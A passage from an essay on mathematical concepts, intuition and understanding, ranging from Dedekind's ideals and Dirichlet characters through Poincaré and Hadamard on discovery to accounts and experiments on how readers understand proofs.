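and none of these four factors splits any further. Dedekind restored unique factorisation by factoring collections of numbers, called ideals. An ideal is closed under addition, and multiplying one of its members by any number in the system gives another member. One example, P, contains every a + b√−5 in which a and b are both even or both odd. Let Q be the ideal built from 3 and 1 + √−5, and Q′ the one built from 3 and 1 − √−5. If each number stands for the ideal of all its multiples, then 2 = P·P, 3 = Q·Q′, 1 + √−5 = P·Q and 1 − √−5 = P·Q′. Both factorisations of 6 become P·P·Q·Q′.

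Dedekind published four versions of the proof that ideals factor uniquely, and the later ones did not repair a false theorem. A follower of Lakatos could still say that the two factorisations of 6 were the counterexample that made ideals necessary. Avigad also notes that people usually value abstraction because it lets one argument cover many cases. Dedekind and Heinrich Weber extended ideals to systems of functions in 1882, but Dedekind evidently thought that ideals gave a better understanding of numbers even before that.

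Mathematicians took even longer to settle on the concepts behind a theorem of Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet. In 1837 he proved that a progression such as 3, 7, 11, 15, … contains infinitely many primes, as long as its terms have no common factor. A modern proof for this progression uses two functions that are both 0 at even numbers. One of them, χ₀, is 1 at every odd number. The other, χ, is 1 at numbers that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, and −1 at numbers that leave remainder 3. Each function's value at a product of two numbers is the product of its values at those numbers, and functions of this kind are called Dirichlet characters. Together the two characters pick out the progression, because half of χ₀(n) − χ(n) is 1 if n belongs to it and 0 otherwise.

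To finish the proof, one studies the series

L(s, χ) = χ(1)/1ˢ + χ(2)/2ˢ + χ(3)/3ˢ + …

At s = 1, L(s, χ) is 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …, which equals π/4. Because this value is finite and not zero, one can show that the sum of χ(p)/p over all primes p is also finite, whereas the sum of 1/p over the odd primes grows without limit. Half the difference between these two sums is the sum of 1/p over the primes in 3, 7, 11, …, so that sum also grows without limit and there must be infinitely many such primes.

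Avigad's *Mathematics and language* (2015) recounts that he and Morris were surprised to find no notion of a character in Dirichlet's papers. Dirichlet instead wrote out expressions for the characters' values. For progressions with difference 5, the numbers 2, 4, 8 and 16 leave remainders 2, 4, 3 and 1 when divided by 5, so any n not divisible by 5 leaves the same remainder as some power 2ᵞ. If ω is a number whose fourth power is 1, one can then write ωᵞ where a modern author writes χ(n). The four choices of ω (1, −1, i and −i) give all four characters. If the difference is not a prime, the expression may need several numbers like ω, each with its own exponent.

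*The concept of "character" in Dirichlet's theorem on primes* (Avigad and Morris, 2012) follows later presentations of the proof, up to Edmund Landau's of 1927, and the practical pressures that changed them. Readers can calculate with Dirichlet's expressions at once, but treating a character as an object makes it easier to do things that are awkward with the expressions. An author can write the series as a function of χ as well as of s, and add up over all the characters without saying how to write each one. The characters can also be divided into the constant one, those with values 1 and −1, and those with complex values. The choice between 2 and 3 for listing the remainders no longer matters.

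### Concepts under deliberate repair

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann said that many everyday concepts have "open texture", meaning that a new case can always turn up that the word's established use doesn't settle. He thought that mathematical concepts were closed. Shapiro (2025) replies that some, such as "polyhedron", were once open. Before Lhuilier, the word's use didn't settle whether a hollow cube was one polyhedron, two, or none.

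Tanswell (2017), in *Conceptual engineering for mathematical concepts*, goes further and argues that mathematical concepts in general have open texture. This makes them suitable for conceptual engineering, in which people assess a concept and deliberately improve it. One might object that mathematical concepts stay fixed once someone has defined them. Schlimm's *Mathematical concepts and investigative practice* (2011) calls this picture Fregean and contrasts it with a Lakatosian one, in which concepts can change. Tanswell answers the objection with Sally Haslanger's distinction between a manifest concept, which people take themselves to be using, and an operative concept, which guides what they do. A formal definition may fix the manifest concept while the operative one still shifts. For example, textbooks can define an ordered pair as a particular kind of set, but mathematicians who use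 pairs rarely care which kind.

Tanswell applies this to a dispute in set theory. Supporters of the universe view think there is a single world of sets, where every question about sets has an answer. Supporters of the multiverse view think there are many such worlds, and that some questions have different answers in different worlds. If "set" is open-textured, the two sides can ask which concept of set would serve mathematics better, without assuming that one of them has misdescribed a concept they already share. This does not settle the dispute, since they may also disagree about what the concept is for.

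### Signs of a bad definition

A good first test of a definition is to try it on ordinary examples. De Jonquières's condition about planes was meant to exclude the picture frame, but it also excludes some dented solids without tunnels. A definition that misclassifies undisputed cases needs to change, even if it handles the difficult case well. The same test can reveal that a formal statement does not mean what its author intended.

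Another sign is a condition that the proof never uses. George Pólya and Gábor Szegő advised mathematicians to check whether a proof needs each of its assumptions, and Cauchy's proof does not need convexity. Conditions that merely look arbitrary are weaker evidence. Currie (1979), in *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics*, observes that complicated conditions seem arbitrary to readers who do not know which counterexamples led to them, and textbooks give Möbius's definition without the joined tetrahedra it was designed to exclude. It is more worrying if an author adds a condition for every new counterexample and the conditions have no other use. A definition like Baltzer's, which makes the theorem true automatically, is worse still.

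Definitions can also be too broad. Currie imagines someone who stretches "polyhedron" until it includes continuous functions, and then has to decide what a function's corners and edges are. Currie judges such stretching by whether it leads to interesting new conjectures, but admits this is hardly a satisfactory answer. The results may also take a long time. Riemann published his work on the zeta function in 1859, 37 years before anyone used it to prove the prime number theorem.

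## Building intuition

A student who has just read Dedekind's definition of an ideal can check whether a collection of numbers is one, but won't know which facts about ideals to expect or which approaches to a problem are worth trying. Mathematicians would say that the student lacks intuition. Philosophers sometimes use the word in a different sense. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré, following Kant, held that intuition is a foundation for all of mathematics, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Poincaré's Philosophy of Mathematics* explains. But he also wrote about intuition as a skill of working mathematicians.

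### Logicians and intuitionalists

Poincaré (1905), in *Intuition and Logic in Mathematics*, sorts mathematicians into logicians, who advance one secure step at a time, and intuitionalists, who guess quickly and are sometimes wrong. Charles Méray, a logician, took several pages to prove that any angle can be divided into equal parts. Felix Klein, an intuitionalist, wanted to know whether a certain kind of function always exists on a given curved surface. He imagined the surface as a sheet of metal with two of its points connected to a battery. The current must flow, and the way it spreads out gives the function. Klein published the argument knowing that it was only a sketch.

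Poincaré thought that mathematicians were born inclined towards either logic or intuition. He cited Joseph Bertrand and Charles Hermite, who went to the same school at the same time. Bertrand drew figures in the air while he talked, while Hermite seemed to look inward. This is weak evidence, and Hermite doesn't fit the division well. He never described a picture in conversation, yet he discovered a great deal and seemed to treat abstract objects as living things. Poincaré concluded that a few people have an intuition that doesn't rely on pictures, a direct sense of what holds an argument together.

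Poincaré thought mathematicians use intuition to find a proof and logic to make it certain. He compared reading a proof to watching a game of chess. Someone who knows only the rules can confirm that every move is legal, but won't know why the player chose it. In the same way, a reader can confirm every step of a proof and still not see why the steps come in that order.

### Sudden ideas

In a 1908 lecture to psychologists in Paris, Poincaré described one of his discoveries. He had spent about two weeks trying to prove that functions of a certain kind could not exist. One night he drank black coffee, could not sleep, and by morning had shown that some of them do exist. Later, on a geological excursion, he was stepping onto an omnibus when it struck him that the transformations he had used to define these functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt certain immediately,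 and checked the details after he got home.

The lecture inspired Hadamard to collect similar reports in *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field* (1945), which divides discovery into four stages. In preparation, a person works hard on the problem, often without success. In incubation, the person turns to other things while, Hadamard believed, unconscious work continues. In illumination, an idea arrives suddenly, and in verification, the person consciously checks it and writes it down. Graham Wallas had already proposed these stages for creative work in general (The Marginalian, 2013), and Liljedahl credits Hadamard with using such a framework to turn Poincaré's ideas into a theory.

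Nearly all of this evidence comes from introspection. Hadamard admits that watching one's own thoughts may disturb them, although he considers this less of a problem for discovery than for other kinds of thinking. Memory is another problem, since Poincaré gave his lecture more than 25 years after the omnibus ride. People are also more likely to remember sudden ideas that worked than ones that failed. Hadamard complained that an earlier questionnaire for mathematicians had asked only about successes, but the one he later sent to eminent colleagues did not ask about failures either.

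Popular stories about mathematicians solving problems in dreams may find little support when someone asks a larger group. Edmond Maillet asked mathematicians whether they had ever solved a problem in a dream. Most of the 69 who replied had never dreamed about mathematics, had dreamed nonsense, or could not say what the dream was about. The one impressive case was second-hand, from Leonard Dickson, who reported that his mother had once recited the solution to a geometry problem in her sleep while her sister took notes.

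The stories also can't show that unconscious work goes on during incubation. A person who returns to a problem after a break may be less tired, or may have forgotten a bad approach. Some mathematicians rarely have sudden ideas. Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal in 2006, writes in *On requests for career advice* that there are "remarkably few 'Eureka!' moments in this business" and that they don't appear for him. He thinks most problems are solved through months of patiently eliminating one approach after another. Hadamard's stages may describe the most memorable discoveries better than the usual ones.

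### Several ways to think about one thing

Thurston was less interested in types of people than in the different abilities each person has. Thurston lists six that matter for mathematics:

- Language, which people use when they remember the quadratic formula as a chant.
- Vision, spatial sense and the sense of movement. Thurston thinks people reason better about shapes big enough to walk around in than about shapes they could hold.
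- Logic and deduction.
- Intuition, association and metaphor, which let people sense that one thing resembles another and then test the comparison.
- Stimulus and response, as when someone sees 3927 × 253 and at once writes one number above the other.
- A sense of process and time, which people use when they think of a function as an action or remember a proof as a series of steps.

This is one mathematician's list, and psychologists might divide the mind differently. But it helps explain why Thurston wanted so many ways of thinking about the derivative. For example, the derivative of f(x) = x² at x = 3 is 6.

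The symbolic way uses the rule that the derivative of xⁿ is nxⁿ⁻¹, so the derivative of x² is 2x, which is 6 when x is 3. This is quick, but a student can do it without knowing what the 6 measures.

Thinking of the derivative as the best straight-line approximation gives the 6 a meaning. Multiplying out,

(3 + h)² = 9 + 6h + h².

When h is small, h² is much smaller, so 9 + 6h is a good estimate of (3 + h)². For h = 0.01 the true value is 9.0601 and the estimate is 9.06, an error of 0.0001. A line of slope 5 through the same point gives 9.05, and its error is about a hundred times larger. A drawing of a square with sides of length 3 also shows where the 6 comes from. If each side grows by h, the square gains two strips of area 3h each and a tiny corner of area h².

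Under a microscope, the curve near x = 3 looks straight. If the view extends 0.001 to either side, the curve strays from the line of slope 6 by at most 0.001², which is a thousandth of the distance from the centre of the view to its edge. At higher magnification, this fraction is even smaller.

The textbook definition considers the ratio of the change in f to the change in x,

((3 + h)² − 9)/h = 6 + h.

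The derivative is 6 if, for every tolerance ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that the ratio is within ε of 6 whenever 0 < |h| < δ. Here the ratio differs from 6 by exactly h, so δ = ε works. The definition confirms what the pictures suggest for x², and it also settles cases where pictures mislead.

Thurston remembers working to absorb each way of thinking about the derivative and reconcile it with the others, and returning to them later with more understanding. He sees no reason for the list to end. His sample entry number 37 describes the derivative in terms of a "Lagrangian section of the cotangent bundle". He remarks that "one person's clear mental image is another person's intimidation".

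### The picture and the definition

In 1981 the education researchers David Tall and Shlomo Vinner distinguished between a person's concept definition and their concept image. The concept definition is the words that specify a concept. The concept image is everything else the person associates with it, including pictures, examples, properties and procedures. Parts of the image can contradict the definition or one another without the person noticing, because different problems bring different parts to mind.

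Roughly, a function is continuous at a point if its value changes as little as you like, provided you stay close enough to that point. Many people also picture a continuous function as a curve they can draw without lifting the pen. The function 1/x is continuous at every point where it has a value, but it has no value at 0, so its graph comes in two pieces. Most of the new university students whom Tall and Vinner questioned judged it by the picture and said it was not continuous.

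The picture is still useful to the students. Poincaré says that the idea of a continuous function began as a chalk mark on a blackboard, which mathematicians gradually replaced with a system of inequalities. Once the inequalities were complete, the chalk mark was no longer logically necessary. But a person who had never had the picture would not know why anyone chose those particular inequalities.

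### A curve with no tangent anywhere

Poincaré says earlier mathematicians would have called it evident that every continuous function has a derivative, since every curve has a tangent. A function can lack a derivative at single points, as |x| does at 0, where its graph has a corner. In 1872 Karl Weierstrass presented a continuous function that has no derivative at any point. Poincaré thought nothing could be more shocking to intuition. He thought intuition misleads people here because they can't imagine a line without width. They picture the curve and its tangent as two narrow bands, and it always seems possible to place two bands so that they overlap slightly without crossing.

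A simpler example, by Teiji Takagi, dates from the early 1900s. Let s(x) be the distance from x to the nearest whole number. Its graph is a zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1. Now add up smaller and smaller zigzags:

T(x) = s(x) + s(2x)/2 + s(4x)/4 + s(8x)/8 + …

Each zigzag is half as high as the one before and has twice as many teeth, so its slopes are still 1 and −1. The heights shrink fast enough for the series to converge uniformly, so T is continuous. Uniform convergence is the unstated assumption Seidel found in Cauchy's proof.

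To see that T has no derivative at any x, start with an interval between consecutive whole numbers that contains x. Cut it in half, keep a half that contains x, and repeat. After m cuts, the first m zigzags are straight lines across the remaining interval, each with slope 1 or −1, and all the later zigzags are zero at both ends of it. So the average slope of T across the interval is a sum of m numbers, each 1 or −1. The next cut adds one more such number, which changes the average slope by exactly 1. If T had a derivative at x, the average slopes would have to approach it, which is impossible if they change by 1 every time. For x = 1/3, they alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on.

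Under the microscope, the graph of x² becomes straighter, but the graph of T keeps showing new zigzags that are proportionally as large as the old ones. People who had met only smooth curves wrongly expected every curve to behave like x². Today a mathematician who studies random motion is familiar with different examples, and so expects a path to be continuous but have no derivative anywhere, and would be surprised by a smooth one.

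Individuals can correct themselves this way, but correction is harder when a whole field shares the same misleading picture, as the Italian school of algebraic geometry did in the early twentieth century.

### Learning rigour, then relaxing it

Tao has described this correction as a normal part of a mathematician's education. In the pre-rigorous stage, students learn from examples and loose ideas, such as slopes and areas in calculus. In the rigorous stage, usually at university, they learn to work with precise definitions, such as those using ε and δ. In the post-rigorous stage, they know rigour well enough to rely on intuition again and can supply the details when needed. The blog post *Terry Tao on rigor in mathematics* (2013) compares the trained mathematician to someone who has internalised an opponent. The mathematician comes up with an idea by intuition, then looks for what is wrong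 with it out of habit.

Tao worries that many students learn that intuitive thinking is "non-rigorous", abandon it, and get stuck at a middle stage where they can handle mathematics only formally. In *On requests for career advice* he says that rigour should instead "destroy bad intuition while clarifying and elevating good intuition". Ideally, students reach a point where a rough argument immediately suggests its rigorous version, and vice versa.

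To get there, he suggests removing an assumption from a standard lemma to see what fails, looking for a second proof, collecting counterexamples, and learning which problems a favourite method cannot solve. If a hard problem suddenly seems easy, he recommends checking whether the same argument would also prove something known to be false. Someone who looks for counterexamples to "every continuous function has a derivative" will soon find |x|, and may start to wonder how bad the exceptions can get.

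### Knowledge that people cannot write down

Even a long list of such advice leaves out something that experts know. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi said that we can know more than we can tell. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left steers to the left, but few cyclists could state the rule, and a beginner who memorised it would still fall off. Polanyi thought that the rules of an art are useful only to people who already have some of the skill. An apprentice who watches and copies a master can pick up rules that neither of them could state.

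Much of mathematical training works like this. *a tale of two rigours*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticizes universities for teaching research by pairing students with mentors and hoping the students pick up the skills. It cites Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* as an attempt to write some of these skills down, which suggests that part of this knowledge can be put into words, though it is hard to know in advance which part. Before Tao wrote down the test for suspiciously easy solutions, a student might have thought that experts just sensed something was wrong.

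### Interviews and brain scans

In the late 1990s the education researcher Leone Burton interviewed 70 research mathematicians in Britain and Ireland, half of them women, a broader group than Hadamard's famous colleagues. She expected to find visual and analytic thinkers, as Poincaré had, but also found people who think mainly by classifying and connecting ideas, a style she called conceptual. Most of the mathematicians used more than one style. Many thought intuition or insight was important in their own research but seldom tried to develop it in their students. The interviews still rely on people's descriptions of their own thinking, so they are better evidence of what mathematicians value than of how intuition works.

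Amalric and Dehaene (2016), in *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*, scanned the brains of 15 professional mathematicians and 15 people of equal academic standing in other fields. The participants heard short statements about algebra, analysis, geometry, topology, or general knowledge of history and nature. They had four seconds to reflect on each statement before judging it true, false or meaningless. Mathematicians judged 63% of the mathematical statements correctly and 65% of the others. The comparison group scored 64% on general knowledge but only 37% on mathematics, where guessing would give 33%.

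When mathematicians thought about mathematical statements, areas towards the top, front and lower sides of the brain became more active, in all four branches of mathematics tested. These areas overlapped with those people use for simple arithmetic and recognising numbers, but barely with those that process sentences or general knowledge. Leaving out statements that referred indirectly to numbers made almost no difference. Difficulty did not explain the activity either, because even easy mathematical statements activated these areas more than hard general ones.

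The results fit what Albert Einstein told Hadamard, that words seemed to play no part in his thinking. But they show only which brain areas are active, and two different kinds of thinking can use the same area. The task was also far from research. A mathematician given four seconds might be relying on intuition, recalling a theorem or looking for a quick counterexample. The participants easily told meaningful mathematical statements from meaningless ones but had much more trouble telling true from false, so any intuition they used was a much better guide to meaning than to truth.

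The scans also cannot show how the mathematicians came to be like this. Daniel Ansari, a neuroscientist who reviewed the study for the journal, says in Scientific American's *How Does a Mathematician's Brain Differ from That of a Mere Mortal?* that learning arithmetic might lay the foundation for advanced mathematics, or that becoming an expert might change how a person does arithmetic. He suggests teaching advanced mathematics to non-mathematicians and tracking what changes.

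Morfoisse, Becuwe and colleagues (2026), in *Initial organization and progressive expansion of the math-responsive brain network*, analysed 149 scans of children aged 5 to 8, taken at yearly intervals starting at the end of preschool. Before the children started school, much the same network as in adults already responded more to mathematical sentences than to others. Parts of it became more selective over the next two years. Mathematicians therefore probably refine a network that nearly everyone has. But the children's age and time at school increased almost together, so the study can't show how much of the change came from lessons.

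### Intuition as learned recognition

About twenty years ago, Avigad wrote about mathematical methods but left intuition aside because he could find nothing substantial to say about it. He now thinks machine learning offers a way to study it. Older theorem-proving programs search for a proof by applying explicit rules, but there are soon too many possibilities to search. With ten possible moves at each step, there are 10²⁰ sequences of 20 moves. A neural network learns from many examples which moves look promising, and nobody can write down the rule it uses. In one early system, a language model sketched a proof and a rule-based program filled in the details. In another project, training a model first on ordinary internet text made it better at writing formal proofs.

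On this view, intuition is recognition learned from experience. That would explain why it is fast, why practice improves it, and why Polanyi's experts can't put it into words. It would also explain the mistake about tangents, since recognition is least reliable for cases unlike those it came from. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof even went through something like Tao's rigorous stage. It learned partly by attempting proofs in the proof assistant Lean, which accepts or rejects each attempt, so it could discard methods that failed without a human judge. The mathematician Daniel Litt came to a similar view of his own work. In Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI*, he says working with AI persuaded him that much of what he does is combine known facts in standard ways, with an occasional new analogy or definition.

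The success of such systems shows that learned recognition can do much of what people credit to intuition, but not that the human brain does it in the same way. Avigad accepts this. He wants to describe the abilities that make up understanding and leave it to other sciences to explain how brains or machines produce them. His own discussion of concepts raises a more serious difficulty. He observes that people do not get a better grasp of groups solely by seeing more groups, and that it may matter more to see how the concept fits into a wider theory. So "experience" has to include proving results, using them and connecting ideas, as Thurston did when he tried to reconcile several ideas of the derivative. The number theorist Andrew Granville says his own understanding comes from "getting your hands dirty", and worries that mathematicians who leave the detailed work to AI will think less well.

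## Testing whether someone understands

Granville's worry is hard to assess without a way to tell whether someone understands a piece of mathematics. A reader can check every line of a proof without understanding it, as Poincaré's comparison with chess suggests. He wrote in 1908 that some readers want only to check the steps, but that to most the proof still seems "engendered by caprice". Bourbaki made much the same remark in 1950. Neither explained what a reader who has only checked the steps is missing, and philosophers have since given two main answers.

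### Abilities

If you ask a teacher what it means for a student to understand complex analysis, the teacher will probably describe the problems the student can solve and the theorems the student can apply. Avigad accepts this kind of answer. In his account, definitions, theorems and proofs are what a person knows, and understanding consists of the abilities that let the person reason with them. Understanding groups, for example, means being able to state the definition, think of examples, tell different kinds of group apart and apply theorems about them. Something either is a group or isn't, but people can understand groups more or less well because they can have more or fewer of these abilities.

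In 2008 Avigad gave an open-ended list of eleven abilities that people may have in mind when they say that someone understands a proof. They include answering a sceptic's questions, giving an outline, explaining why a step is natural, giving examples, saying where the proof needs each hypothesis, and generalising the result.

Avigad had earlier tried to describe understanding as a stock of methods, something like computer programs for reasoning, but found this too detailed. A number theorist may be able to recognise a statement as a special case of a theorem in algebra, and it doesn't matter which mental process makes this possible. For the same reason, he thinks such abilities can belong to a student, a computer program or a whole community.

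The vagueness is deliberate, because people use the word "understand" loosely and expect more of an expert than of a student. But it leaves teachers with little guidance about which abilities matter most or how to help someone who lacks them.

### Plans

Hamami and Morris (2023), in *Understanding in Mathematics*, start from how people make proofs. An author begins with the goal of proving the theorem and keeps breaking it into smaller goals until each one takes a single inference. These goals form a branching plan, and the written proof reports the inferences in order. To understand the proof, a reader has to recover this plan and be able to reach each of the author's decisions by their own reasoning.

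For example, an author might prove that n² + 3n is always even by treating even n and odd n separately. A reader recovers the plan by noticing that the two calculations are cases of one argument. The reader could easily have thought of the split too, because separating even and odd is a standard thing to try with whole numbers.

James McKay's 1959 proof of a theorem of Cauchy's about groups is much harder to understand in this sense. Suppose a group has n elements and a prime number p divides n. The theorem is that the number of elements x with xᵖ = 1 is a multiple of p. McKay considers all lists of p elements whose product, in order, is 1. There are nᵖ⁻¹ of them, because anyone can choose the first p − 1 elements freely, and then only one choice of the last makes the product 1. Moving the first element of such a list to the end gives another such list. If all the elements are equal, the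 move changes nothing, and the repeated element is a solution of xᵖ = 1. Otherwise, because p is prime, repeating the move produces p different lists. So if there are r solutions and s families of p lists, then

nᵖ⁻¹ = r + sp.

Since p divides both nᵖ⁻¹ and sp, it also divides r.

A reader can easily check each step but may have no idea why anyone would think of those lists. Hamami and Morris would say that the reader cannot reproduce the author's first decision. McKay's introduction motivates the lists with the case p = 2. In a group's multiplication table, each row contains 1 exactly once. If ab = 1, then ba = 1 too, so the 1s off the diagonal come in pairs. If the number of rows is even, the number of 1s on the diagonal must also be even, and these mark the elements with x² = 1. For example, an equilateral triangle has six symmetries. Four of them, the three flips and doing nothing, give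 1 when done twice, and the other two, the turns, undo each other. For general p, the proof uses lists of p elements instead of pairs, and moves the first element to the end instead of swapping a and b.

Since a plan has parts, we can say roughly how much of a proof someone understands and where the gap is. In the school-algebra proof about sums of two squares, most readers don't understand the decision to subtract 2abcd and add it back.

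### Where the accounts disagree

Hamami and Morris regard the two accounts as compatible, because theirs describes the process of coming to understand a proof and Avigad's describes the result. But they think some of the eleven abilities aren't part of understanding a proof. They assign answering a sceptic and finding generalisations to verification, and treat giving examples and drawing diagrams as signs of general mathematical skill.

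A student might be able to explain why McKay chose those lists but be unable to work out a single example. Hamami and Morris would say this student could understand the proof fully, while Avigad would say part of the understanding is missing. Another student might be able to defend every line but have no idea where the lists came from. Avigad would credit this student with part of the understanding, while Hamami and Morris would say the student has mostly just verified the proof.

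The accounts also differ about forgetting, at least on a literal reading. Hamami and Morris define understanding a proof as having been able to reconstruct its plan, so someone who did so twenty years ago and has since forgotten everything still counts as understanding it. Avigad's definition avoids this problem because that person no longer has the abilities it requires.

Some proofs never had a rational plan, perhaps because the author found them partly by luck or a computer produced them. Hamami and Morris reply that a reader can proceed as if there were a plan. They add that some of Euler's and Gauss's proofs anticipate group theory, so later readers could construct plans that Euler and Gauss could not have had. But if readers may invent the plan, understanding a proof amounts to being able to find the proof by a sensible route, which Avigad already counts among the relevant abilities.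 The plan account seems better for working out what a particular reader is missing, and Avigad's covers more of what people mean by understanding.

### Lemmas and abstraction

Nobody can think about every step of a long proof at once. Avigad compares the problem to assembling a complex machine on a table, with some parts on nearby shelves and others in a warehouse. The worker builds one section at a time and clears away whatever that section doesn't need. Lemmas let a reader do the same. After proving that the norm of a product is the product of the norms, a reader can forget about conjugates and remember only that result while finishing the theorem about sums of two squares. Software engineers call a system modular if people can build and understand its parts separately. In a plan like those Hamami and Morris describe, each part is a branch, and a reader who gets lost in the details can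 ask which branch those details belong to.

Abstraction reduces what a reader has to keep in mind. McKay's proof works for any finite group, so the reader can ignore whether the group's elements are numbers or symmetries and think only about multiplying and counting. But someone who has cited a lemma without working through its proof may not be able to tell what happens when an assumption changes.

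### Reading a diagram

Trained readers use some abilities without noticing them. One of Avigad's examples is Proposition 16 in Book I of Euclid's *Elements*. Euclid extends the base BC of a triangle ABC beyond C to a point D and proves that the exterior angle ACD is greater than the angle at A.

Let E be the midpoint of AC. Draw the line from B to E and continue it for the same distance to a point F. The triangles ABE and CFE have two pairs of equal sides with equal angles between them, so they are congruent. The angle at A therefore equals the angle ACF. This is clearly smaller than ACD, so the angle at A is smaller than ACD too.

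Euclid's axioms and earlier propositions justify every step of this proof except the one marked "clearly", where the reader sees in the diagram that the line CF runs inside the angle ACD. The philosopher Kenneth Manders observed that Euclid relies on diagrams for facts like this one, such as which side of a line a point is on, but not for exact measurements. So a reader also has to know what to ignore, such as two sides that happen to look equal in the drawing. Avigad, with Edward Dean and John Mumma, worked out that the step is justified because F is on the same side of the line CD as E, and on the same side of the line AC as D. They wanted to describe the skill, and left open how people exercise it.

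The step can fail on a sphere, where great circles serve as straight lines. Put B at the north pole, and A and C on the equator. The angles at A and C are both right angles, so the exterior angle at C is also a right angle and is no greater than the angle at A. The rest of the proof still works, but F lands on the south pole, which is on the extension of BC, so the line CF runs along CD instead of inside the angle.

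### Seven kinds of question

Teachers need questions they can set and mark. *An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics* (Mejía-Ramos, Fuller, Weber and colleagues, 2012) proposes seven kinds. Three concern particular statements and the links between them, and four concern the proof as a whole. Here is one question of each kind about the Gaussian-integer proof that a product of two sums of two squares is a sum of two squares.

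| Kind | Question | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of terms | What is the norm of 3 − 2i? | (3 − 2i)(3 + 2i) = 13. |
| Logical status | The proof ends with "If x = N(α) and y = N(β)". Why must such an α exist? | The theorem assumes that x = a² + b², so α = a + bi has norm x. |
| Justification | Why is the conjugate of αβ equal to α′β′? | Replacing i by −i throughout a correct multiplication gives another correct one. |
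| Summary | What is the main idea? | Sums of two squares are the norms of Gaussian integers, and norms multiply. |
| Modular structure | Which part of the proof has nothing to do with x and y? | The rule N(αβ) = N(α)N(β), which the author proves first and then applies. |
| Transfer | How would you adapt the proof to numbers of the form a² + 2b²? | Use the numbers a + b√−2, whose norm is a² + 2b². |
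| Examples | Use the method to write 10 · 13 as a sum of two squares. | (3 + i)(3 + 2i) = 7 + 9i, so 130 = 7² + 9². |

The summary and modular-structure questions test whether a reader has recovered the plan. The example question tests what Hamami and Morris would call general skill. Mathematicians also mentioned two kinds of comprehension that are missing from the model: recognising where a proof stops being routine, and seeing why the obvious approach fails. Both are close to what McKay's puzzled reader lacks. A student could answer all seven questions above and still not know why anyone would bring i into a problem about whole numbers.

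### Training readers

Structured proofs are meant to improve understanding by giving the main ideas first and putting the details at lower levels, because a proof written as one long sequence can hide its overall method. Fuller, Weber and colleagues (2014) tested this format. In an early report of their work, students who read structured proofs were better at summarising the key ideas but slightly worse on other questions, though the second difference was not statistically significant. Roy, Inglis and Alcock (2017), in *Multimedia resources designed to support learning from written proofs*, found that students who used proofs with spoken commentary and animations did about as well as others immediately afterwards but remembered less later.

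*Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension* (Hodds, Alcock and Inglis, 2014) reports three experiments that trained students in how to read proofs, without changing the proofs. In about 20 minutes, students learn to stop after each line and ask whether they understand the idea, why the author used it, and how it connects to other lines or to things they already know. They also learn to distinguish a real explanation from a paraphrase or a comment like "that makes sense".

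The first experiment randomly divided 76 mathematics undergraduates into two equal groups. One group had the training, and the other read about the history of right-angled triangles. Everyone then studied a proof that there are infinitely many primes of the form 4k + 3, commented on it aloud line by line, and took a test with two questions of each of the seven kinds. The trained students scored 18.2 out of 28 on average and the others 14.2, a difference of almost one standard deviation. The trained students also gave about twice as many real explanations, 11.5 against 5.8. For comparison, third-year students outscored first-year students by about 3 points.

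The second experiment tracked students' eye movements as they read silently, with usable data from 28 of them. Trained students scored 7.56 out of 10 and the others 5.56. The trained students also moved their eyes between lines more often, as research mathematicians do, and rested them on each spot slightly longer, 301 milliseconds against 276.

The third experiment took place in ordinary calculus lectures. Of the 107 first-year students in the analysis, about half had 15 minutes of training while the rest read about time management. The trained group scored 0.41 standard deviations higher immediately afterwards, and 0.35 higher on a different proof 20 days later. These effects are less than half the size of the first experiment's, but substantial for 15 minutes of training. Students evidently applied some of the training to a new proof, though Hodds and colleagues don't know whether the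 students changed how they studied outside the experiment.

Scores on the seven kinds of question also rose and fell together closely enough for one overall number to summarise them. Davies (2020), in *Comparative Judgment and Proof*, likewise argues that proof comprehension has a single dimension in early undergraduate mathematics. Understanding could still be a bundle of separate abilities, though. Abilities that students learn in the same courses would probably improve together even if they were distinct, and a test with only two questions of each kind is a poor way to separate them.

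### Performing without understanding

The most common objection to defining understanding by abilities is that people can perform well without understanding, so good performance is at most a sign of it. A student can learn that the norm of a + bi is a² + b² and calculate every norm correctly without knowing what norms are for. Education researchers often distinguish procedural knowledge, skill at calculating, from conceptual knowledge, which lets a student handle unfamiliar problems. Mejía-Ramos and colleagues noticed a similar problem with one of their own sample questions, which students could answer by matching symbols. They suggested also giving students a bad choice and asking why the proof would fail with it.

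Avigad replies that abilities can account for conceptual knowledge too, if we describe them suitably. For example, the ability to calculate norms is different from the ability to notice that a norm would help with a problem. A student who can only calculate lacks most of the abilities involved, so a good test has to vary the problem.

One could ask whether the product of two sums of three squares is always a sum of three squares. A student who has only memorised the proof for two squares may say yes and try to add a third term to every line, while one who understands it will look for numbers with three whole-number parts and a norm that multiplies. No such numbers exist, because 3 = 1² + 1² + 1² and 5 = 2² + 1² + 0² are sums of three squares but their product, 15, is not. The philosopher Stephen Grimm thinks that understanding any system involves anticipating how a change in one part would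 affect the others, and this question requires a student to do that.

A student seems to understand a proof if they can outline it, motivate it, adapt it and say where it breaks down. It is hard to name anything else they would need. A feeling of insight isn't enough, since people can have that feeling about arguments that turn out to be wrong. But every test has a limited number of questions, and someone who has seen many similar ones can pass by remembering the answers. New variations make this less likely but can't rule it out.

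### What a community can understand

Mathematicians often say that a result advanced "our" understanding of a subject. Avigad thinks they mean that the research community can now do things it couldn't do before, and perhaps no single member can do all of them.

Suppose one mathematician knows the rule for norms and sees how the theorem about sums of two squares follows from it, but can't prove the rule. A colleague can prove the rule but has never thought about sums of squares. Together they can answer a sceptic about any step. If someone asks about numbers of the form a² + 2b², the colleague can confirm that a similar rule holds for a + b√−2, and the first mathematician can see that a similar theorem follows. Neither could do this alone, but they can if they talk to each other, so by Avigad's standard the pair understands the proof.

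Hamami and Morris treat several co-authors as a single collective author, and we could treat readers the same way. Different people could reconstruct different branches of the plan, but someone would still have to see why those branches together make a proof. The first mathematician does that here, though it is much harder for a theorem like the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is spread across hundreds of articles by many authors.

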